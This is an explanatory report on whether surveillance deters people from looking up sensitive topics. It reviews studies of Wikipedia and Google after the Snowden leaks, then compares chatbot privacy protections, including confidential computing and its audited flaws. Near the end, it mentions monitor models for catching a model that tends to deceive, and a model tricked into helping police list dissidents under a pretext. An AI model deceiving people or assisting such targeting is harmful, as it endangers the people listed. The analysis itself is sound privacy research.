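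On 6 June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. Some of the documents described PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. The surveillance was years old, but far more people now knew about it, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after the leaks.

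Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 articles on the English Wikipedia from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million views in all. The articles matched terrorism-related keywords on a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor the media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Penney then fitted this equation to the totals:

views in month *t* = *a* + *b* × (months since the start) + *c* × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + *d* × (months since the disclosures) + error

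Here *b* is the trend before June 2013, *c* is the sudden jump or fall, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards. A chilling effect should make *c* negative, and one that keeps growing should make *d* negative too.

| Wikipedia articles | Fall in views in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Over 30% |
| The same without the article on Hamas | Just under 25% |
| The 30 that raised most privacy concern | About 26% |
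| Security agencies and related subjects | About 19%, not statistically significant |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2%, not statistically significant |
| The whole English Wikipedia | 15% |

Penney removed the Hamas article because its readership soared during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without it, the trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. Subtracting the 15% fall in views across Wikipedia leaves about 10 percentage points that the disclosures might explain. The result is less clear because views of articles on security agencies fell by 19%, only seven points less than views of the most sensitive articles. However, the gap widened to 18 points when Penney corrected for the similarity between consecutive months' figures.

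Penney also had 415 online workers rate the subjects, including by how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney treats this as a sign of chilling because the workers' other ratings were lower, though it is still below the middle of the scale.

There are two serious objections. First, *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in the Wikipedia volunteers' newspaper, The Signpost, points out that the counts covered only desktop computers while readers were moving to phones. This could explain a slow decline better than a sudden drop. Second, *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) found that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before PRISM became public. The Boston Marathon bombing that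 April may have sent people to articles on terrorism for a few weeks. Salzberg also found no long-term decline in data up to 2018.

Salzberg was the US Justice Department's expert in a lawsuit over NSA surveillance, and Penney had given evidence for the other side, the foundation that runs Wikipedia. Whatever their roles in the case, anyone can check the date of the peak. The disclosures may well have deterred some readers in June 2013, but Penney's suggestion that the effect would be long-term, and possibly permanent, now looks wrong.

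In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) studied Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries during 2013. The terms came from the same Homeland Security list, a list of embarrassing subjects and Google's most popular searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get a person into trouble. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the American government fell by roughly 10% after the disclosures. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms also fell.

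Google publishes these figures only as an index relative to all searches, so a term can fall in the index just because people search more for other things. The results also vary between versions of the study. Penney cites a fall of 5%, half the size. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, describes an early version in which the change appeared in the United States but not elsewhere. The post describes the change as small but definite, and calls it "a wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. China was one of the eleven countries, but few people there used Google, and those who did often connected through a VPN that made them appear to be somewhere else. The study therefore provides very little evidence about Chinese users.

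Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* found even less reaction. It tracked American web use from May 2013 to January 2014, mainly with data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Searches about the NSA and Snowden rose, though more people searched for the British royal baby born that July. Interest in privacy soon returned to its old level or fell below it. The number of people using Tor, which hides who is visiting a website, grew by at most 10%, and only for a few weeks. These findings don't directly contradict the other two studies, because people can avoid a risky subject without reading about privacy or installing anything, but they do make a large and lasting change less likely.

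People's own accounts suggest a bigger effect. Among Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 17% told the Pew Research Center (2015) that they had at least somewhat changed how they used search engines. Marthews and Tucker cite a survey by PEN, the American writers' organisation, in which 28% of the members who replied said they had censored themselves. Writers who had censored themselves may have been more likely to reply.

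Together, the studies suggest a modest and probably temporary fall in countries where reading about terrorism was generally legal. People might react more strongly in Russia, which now fines people for some searches under a law that took effect in September 2025. Comparing Russian searches before and after that date would be a good test.

### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

The best evidence from an authoritarian country comes from an experiment with university students in Beijing between 2015 and 2017. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports that giving some students free access to the uncensored internet did not by itself lead them to seek out politically sensitive information. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* gives the number of students as 1,400, while Quartz's *Access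 to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* gives 1,800.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to look at foreign news. For four months these students could earn $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of The New York Times, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship. They kept reading after the payments stopped, spending 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students who had received only the access. Later, 23% of the newly exposed students paid $4.50 a month to keep the access. The reading also made them more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan on leaving China, according to the American Economic Association, which published the study.

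Chen and Yang conclude that demand for uncensored information was low, but not permanently so. They did not set out to test whether lack of interest or fear mattered more. But $2.50 is little reward for risking trouble with the police, so fear probably had not kept most of these students away from the foreign sites. Many may not have known what they were missing or where to look. The invitation from university researchers may also have made the sites seem safer.

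If the same is true of chatbots, most people in China who never ask about June 1989 are not censoring themselves, because the question doesn't occur to them. Because so few people would ask, a larger share of a filter's flags would also be wrong.

The experiment took place years before ChatGPT. A limited search found no study of whether people in China, Russia or their diasporas avoid asking chatbots about history, though one may exist, particularly in Chinese or Russian. The closest study found was *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey about Weibo, the Chinese social network. Its questions included whether people would censor themselves more strictly after Weibo began to disclose information about users' internet addresses. But the survey included only people who said they already censored themselves, so its results can't be used to estimate how common self-censorship is. It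 also concerned posts that others could read.

### Why unasked questions are hard to count

Logs don't record the questions people decide not to ask, so to measure them a researcher has to estimate how many people would have asked if they had felt safe. Penney quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove as saying that the main evidence is often a person's own claim to have been deterred, which anyone can make, and that independent proof may be impossible to produce.

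Frightened people are also unlikely to tell a stranger the truth. A writer for WhoWhatWhy recalls being asked in a Chinese quarantine hotel which websites they had visited. The writer claimed to have used only domestic ones, despite reading The New York Times and The Guardian every day. Others will avoid the survey altogether. Even in the harmless London study by Ive and colleagues, one person withdrew because it made them uncomfortable. A survey about forbidden history would probably lose many more people, and theirs would be the answers researchers most needed.

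Wikipedia publishes the number of views for every article, which made Penney's study possible. Chatbot companies do not publish counts of questions on individual historical subjects. Even if they did, questions about 1989 could fall because users were afraid, bored or tired of being refused an answer, or because they had switched to another service or started using a code word.

Survey researchers can study a sensitive question without asking frightened people to answer it directly. They could show half the respondents a list of four harmless subjects and the other half the same list with the Tiananmen killings added, then ask only how many of the subjects each person would be willing to raise with a chatbot. If the first group averages 3.2 and the second 3.6, about 40% of people would be willing to ask about Tiananmen, though nobody has had to say so. To measure the chilling effect, the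 researchers could first remind a random half of each group that the service links chats to a phone number, and see whether the percentage is lower among those reminded. The method needs a large sample, and it fails if seeing the word "Tiananmen" makes people close the page.

### Harm without a reader

A chilling effect depends on what people believe about surveillance, so it can do harm even if no official ever opens a log. A teacher in Perm who is afraid to ask why the Soviet Union invaded Poland may teach the textbook's version to thirty pupils. Penney argues more generally that people who are afraid to look things up will know less about public affairs, which harms public debate. Fear of asking about massacres and deportations also causes a private loss, because the people with most reason to ask often have a relative who was there.

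People who censor their own questions lose less when the chatbot would not have given a direct answer anyway. Kimi, for example, might have returned only an error message to a question about 1989. The people who lose most are those who could have had a good answer at little risk, such as a Chinese student in Toronto with access to an American service.

Marthews and Tucker stress that they measured the effect of surveillance becoming widely known, not of the surveillance itself. A public warning that chatbots record everything could likewise frighten people who are in very little danger into censoring their own questions.

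## Which protections work, and against whom

People who are afraid to ask a chatbot about a massacre or a famine can take precautions instead of staying silent. How much a precaution helps depends on whom they fear: the provider's staff, a state with power over the provider, someone watching the network, or someone holding their phone or computer.

| Protection | Provider's staff | State with power over the provider | Network watcher | Holder of the device | Can an outsider check it? |
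|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training opt-out | No | No | No | No | No |
| Deletion | Once the last copy goes | Only if no demand comes first | No | Mostly | Only that the chat has left the screen |
| Temporary chat | Once the last copy goes | Only if no demand comes first | No | Mostly | Only that the chat is not in the history |
| No account | Hides the name, not the text | Partly | No | Partly | Partly, by recording traffic |
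| Zero-retention contract | Mostly | For past chats | No | No | Rarely |
| Third-party hosting | Stops the developer, not the host | Stops the developer's state, not the host's | No | No | Rarely |
| Open-weight model on one's own computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Confidential computing | Yes, if hardware and code are sound | Mostly | No | Depends on what the app saves | Partly |

"No" under "network watcher" means the protection adds little to ordinary encryption, which hides the words of a chat but may let someone watching the traffic guess its topic.

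### Settings, contracts and other people's servers

Turning off training doesn't keep a chat from any of these parties. The company still stores it, staff may still read it, and a court can still demand it. With Claude, turning off training does shorten the retention period.

Deleting a chat helps most against someone who gets hold of the phone, because the chat disappears from the app at once. The company can keep its own copies for months. Christakis points out that neither deleting chats nor using temporary ones helps when an agency asks the company to preserve the data. The court order against OpenAI had the same effect on users who weren't suspected of anything.

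A temporary chat is similar, except that it never appears in the visible history. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains that the provider still receives readable text, can scan it for abuse and, in ChatGPT's case, may keep it for up to 30 days.

Some services let people ask questions without signing in. The log then lacks a name or phone number but still contains an internet address, which an internet provider can usually match to a customer. A VPN hides that address from the chatbot company, but the user has to trust the VPN company. Neither precaution helps if the prompt itself contains identifying details, such as a mention of an aunt in Beijing and the university she attended.

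Under a zero-retention contract, the provider promises a business customer to discard each exchange after answering it. That kept such customers outside the OpenAI order. But the customer can't inspect the provider's servers, and a state might order the provider to start recording. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two newer arrangements for businesses. OpenAI combines zero retention with automated safety review, so that its staff need not see the text. Anthropic is introducing storage in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. If a university used this storage, a state that wanted a historian's chats would probably go to the university.

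When people rent an open-weight model from another company, their questions go to that host instead of the developer, and the host's government may be able to obtain them. If an American company runs DeepSeek's model in Virginia, American police can seek the log with a warrant, but Chinese police have no direct way to demand it.

Some hosts are careless with prompts or misuse them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The test exposed a breach or misuse, and the routing service OpenRouter then disconnected three hosts. This method can catch a host that leaks prompts, but it can't prove that a host keeps no record of them.

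### A model on one's own computer

Running an open-weight model at home is the easiest protection to check. If the model still answers with the Wi-Fi off, it isn't sending the question to a provider. The model's files can't send anything by themselves, but the program that runs them could save a question and send it later. A recording of the computer's network traffic would show that connection.

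Privacy advocates generally favour running AI models on the user's own device. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, find AI features less worrying when they run entirely on the device. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a blog post by someone who also wrote on the subject for the American Civil Liberties Union, calls local computing the baseline step for privacy. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, asked five chatbots how likely unpublished ideas were to leak, and the precautions they suggested included moving sensitive work to local, offline models.

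Running a model locally doesn't protect against someone with physical access to the computer, and it can increase the risk because many programs save every chat as a file. Disk encryption protects a laptop that is switched off, unless an officer can make the owner unlock it.

### How confidential computing works

The largest models need more hardware than most people own, so the question has to go to a server, which normally has to decrypt it to answer. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* mentions techniques for computing on text that stays encrypted, but they are expensive. Confidential computing instead lets one company run a chip while another, the chip's maker, secures it. Christakis and Swire describe how Meta does this for its chatbot in WhatsApp:

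1. AMD and Nvidia chips seal off part of the server. Neither the server's operating system nor Meta's administrators should be able to read what is inside.
2. The user's phone asks the sealed part for a signed statement of the code it is running. The phone compares this with the version that Meta has publicly logged, and sends nothing if they differ.
3. The phone and the sealed part agree on a temporary key. The phone encrypts the question, and only the code in the sealed part can use the key to decrypt it.
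4. The encrypted question passes through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can see who is asking but not what, while Meta can see that a question has arrived but not who sent it.
5. The model answers inside the sealed part, which encrypts the reply, wipes the text from its memory and writes nothing to disk.

*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a similar exchange for an Nvidia chip. Each message includes a one-time number so that nobody can reuse a recorded message.

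If all this works, the provider has no conversation to give a state. A government could order the company to install code that copies the text, but phones should not connect unless the company also logged the new version, and outsiders might notice the log entry. Nobody could detect a secret change to an ordinary chatbot server that way. The user still has to trust the chip maker and hope that the published code has no serious flaws.

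The label "confidential inference" doesn't guarantee users any privacy. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that such systems can protect the user's text, the company's model or both, so a provider could use sealed hardware only to stop thieves from copying its model.

### What people can use now

| Service | What it covers | Sealed hardware | Outside review | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
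| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | AI requests that Apple devices send to its servers | Yes | Outsiders can inspect the software | Covers Apple's own AI features, not other companies' apps |
| Google's Private AI Compute | At its 2025 launch, some features on Pixel phones | Yes | NCC Group | Did not cover ordinary Gemini chats at launch |
| Meta's Incognito Chat | Text chats with Meta AI | Yes | Trail of Bits and NCC Group, on the underlying system | Keeps no history |
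| Confer | All chats | Yes | None found | Small service with a short record |
| Proton's Lumo | Stored chats | No | None found | Proton handles readable text before encrypting it |

Meta announced Incognito Chat on 13 May 2026 and planned to release it over several months. Five days earlier it had removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's private messages, so users can't assume that a company will keep such a feature. Many of the people with the most reason to use Incognito Chat live in mainland China, where WhatsApp is blocked.

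Confer comes from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal. According to heise online's *Confer*, users register by creating a passkey, a digital credential that a fingerprint or a PIN can protect. Other keys derived from the passkey stay on the device, so Confer cannot use them. Marlinspike says that not even he can read the chats, according to Constantin's *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (2026).

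Lumo, from the Swiss company Proton, encrypts chats for storage so that Proton can't read them afterwards. But it has to process each question before encrypting it, and a forum user in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* said it did not use sealed hardware for this. That is weak evidence, and Proton may have changed the system since. Encrypted storage protects against a later demand for old chats, but it doesn't protect against an order to record new ones or hide metadata. In 2021 a Swiss order made Proton log a French climate activist's internet address, although the activist's emails stayed encrypted.

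ChatGPT and Claude do not offer ordinary users anything comparable. OpenAI began testing sealed processing with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026.

### What auditors and attackers found

The security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's system before launch, eight of them serious. Meta fixed all eight, including one that would have let the software managing the server feed false hardware information to the sealed part and read its memory. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that sealed hardware is no "silver bullet". Another company, NCC Group, spent 115 working days reviewing the part that summarises messages. It confirmed that this part kept no data but warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not working together. Both reviews predate Incognito Chat, which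 uses the same system.

The signed statement proves that the right code is running somewhere, but not that the user's connection ends at that machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the statement to the connection, and none stopped the attack. According to SC Media, Meta's system is among those affected.

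Physical access is another weakness. Researchers have broken sealed hardware by placing a device between the processor and its memory. A stranger can't easily do that in a guarded data centre, but the company that owns the building can, and police might be able to force their way in. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* argues that the technology's foundations are especially shaky against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself.

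Miller describes simpler mistakes by smaller providers. Phala, one of the hosts OpenRouter apparently disconnected, had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, attackers ran malicious code through an administrative route that had no password. Reviewers at teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had flagged the missing password in August, three months before the attack, but missed the two flaws that made it dangerous. In Venice's encrypted service, an insider could have substituted a key and read the answers. That flaw went unnoticed in four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own.

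These failures are problems with particular services more than with the idea. Outsiders could find some of the failures because the companies had published their code and signed statements. Outsiders cannot examine an ordinary chatbot's servers in that way.

### A student writing about the famine

Suppose a student from Anhui, one of the provinces worst hit by the famine of 1959 to 1961, is writing a dissertation in Melbourne. The student wants to know how many people died in one county, and has notes from a great-uncle who kept his village's grain accounts and still lives there.

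If the student uses DeepSeek's app, the company stores the questions in China, where police can demand them without a judge's approval. The police can't easily reach the student, but they can visit the great-uncle. The chat history also stays in the app, where an officer could read it if the student flew home with the phone. The answers may also be poor. In tests by Naseh and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 model censored most questions about the Great Leap Forward, and the app can add another filter.

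If the student ran R1 on a home computer, DeepSeek would have no log, but the student would probably get the same stock answers because the developer trained the censorship into the weights. The full model is far too large for an ordinary laptop, so the student would more likely use one of DeepSeek's small versions, which censored very little in the same study. But a small model stores fewer facts and may well give a false death toll for an obscure county.

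An American service in temporary mode would probably give the best answer. The app's history would not show the question. The company would receive it and might keep it for a month, but Chinese police would ordinarily have to request it through the American Justice Department.

The temporary chat seems the best choice for the death toll, and the local model is better for the great-uncle's notes. The student could ask the model only to translate or summarize the notes, so gaps in its knowledge would matter less. It could still soften a passage, so the student should check the result against the original. Someone who feared the American authorities more than the Chinese ones would choose differently. EFF's *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide reviewed in August 2026, also says that no single recommendation suits everyone, and gives research on human rights abuses as an example of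 a use that may carry some risk.

### Sealed Mode and the problem of abuse

Christakis proposed Sealed Mode in March 2026 because a temporary chat mainly keeps a conversation out of the user's history, but the company can still share it among its staff and systems. In Sealed Mode, staff could read a chat only in exceptional cases, and a permanent log would record each time they did. The chatbot could remember facts such as a user's medicines, but only inside the sealed area. Christakis recommends encryption and, where feasible, sealed hardware, so that users do not have to rely on the company's promises. An independent check would also be essential, through either a technical standard or a regulator's certificate.

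Christakis and Swire regard Incognito Chat as the first real version of the idea. Meta's system is stricter in one respect, because it carries no memory from one session to the next.

One objection to sealing chats is that providers need to read some of them to catch abuse, and that people planning violence or fraud would choose the sealed mode. OpenAI could flag the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account only because its systems could read the chats. Anthropic also discovered by reading chats that Chinese police and Iranian security units were using Claude against dissidents, so sealing every chat could take some protection away from dissidents too.

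Christakis responds to the objection by proposing a sealed mode that refuses questions outside one subject, such as health. Automatic checks would look for a few severe dangers, and staff would step in only when a check found one. This may work for health, but people who ask about forbidden history need a mode that covers every subject, and the objection still fully applies to such a mode.

Meta's mode covers every subject and moves the safety checks inside the sealed hardware. The model can refuse a request, and separate filters can block one without Meta seeing it. Meta can also temporarily block users who repeatedly try to get round the rules, and users can report conversations. Christakis and Swire concede that these checks will miss new tricks and slow manipulation over many messages, but so do the checks on ordinary services. They also argue that police have plenty of other evidence,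 such as location records and cloud backups. A company may even prefer not to see chats, because closer monitoring creates more evidence for anyone who later sues it.

Marlinspike goes further and wants companies to stop monitoring users altogether. According to Constantin, he said in a November 2026 interview that companies now rate all of a user's activity for "badness" and have people read the worst of it. He wants companies to train narrow models that each spot one kind of bad behaviour, and to use those to check the general models. This could catch a model that tends to deceive people. It would do less about a well-behaved model that helps a police officer compile a list of dissidents because the officer called the work market research. A filter inside the sealed hardware might refuse the request, but the company would not learn who made it and could not warn the people on the list.
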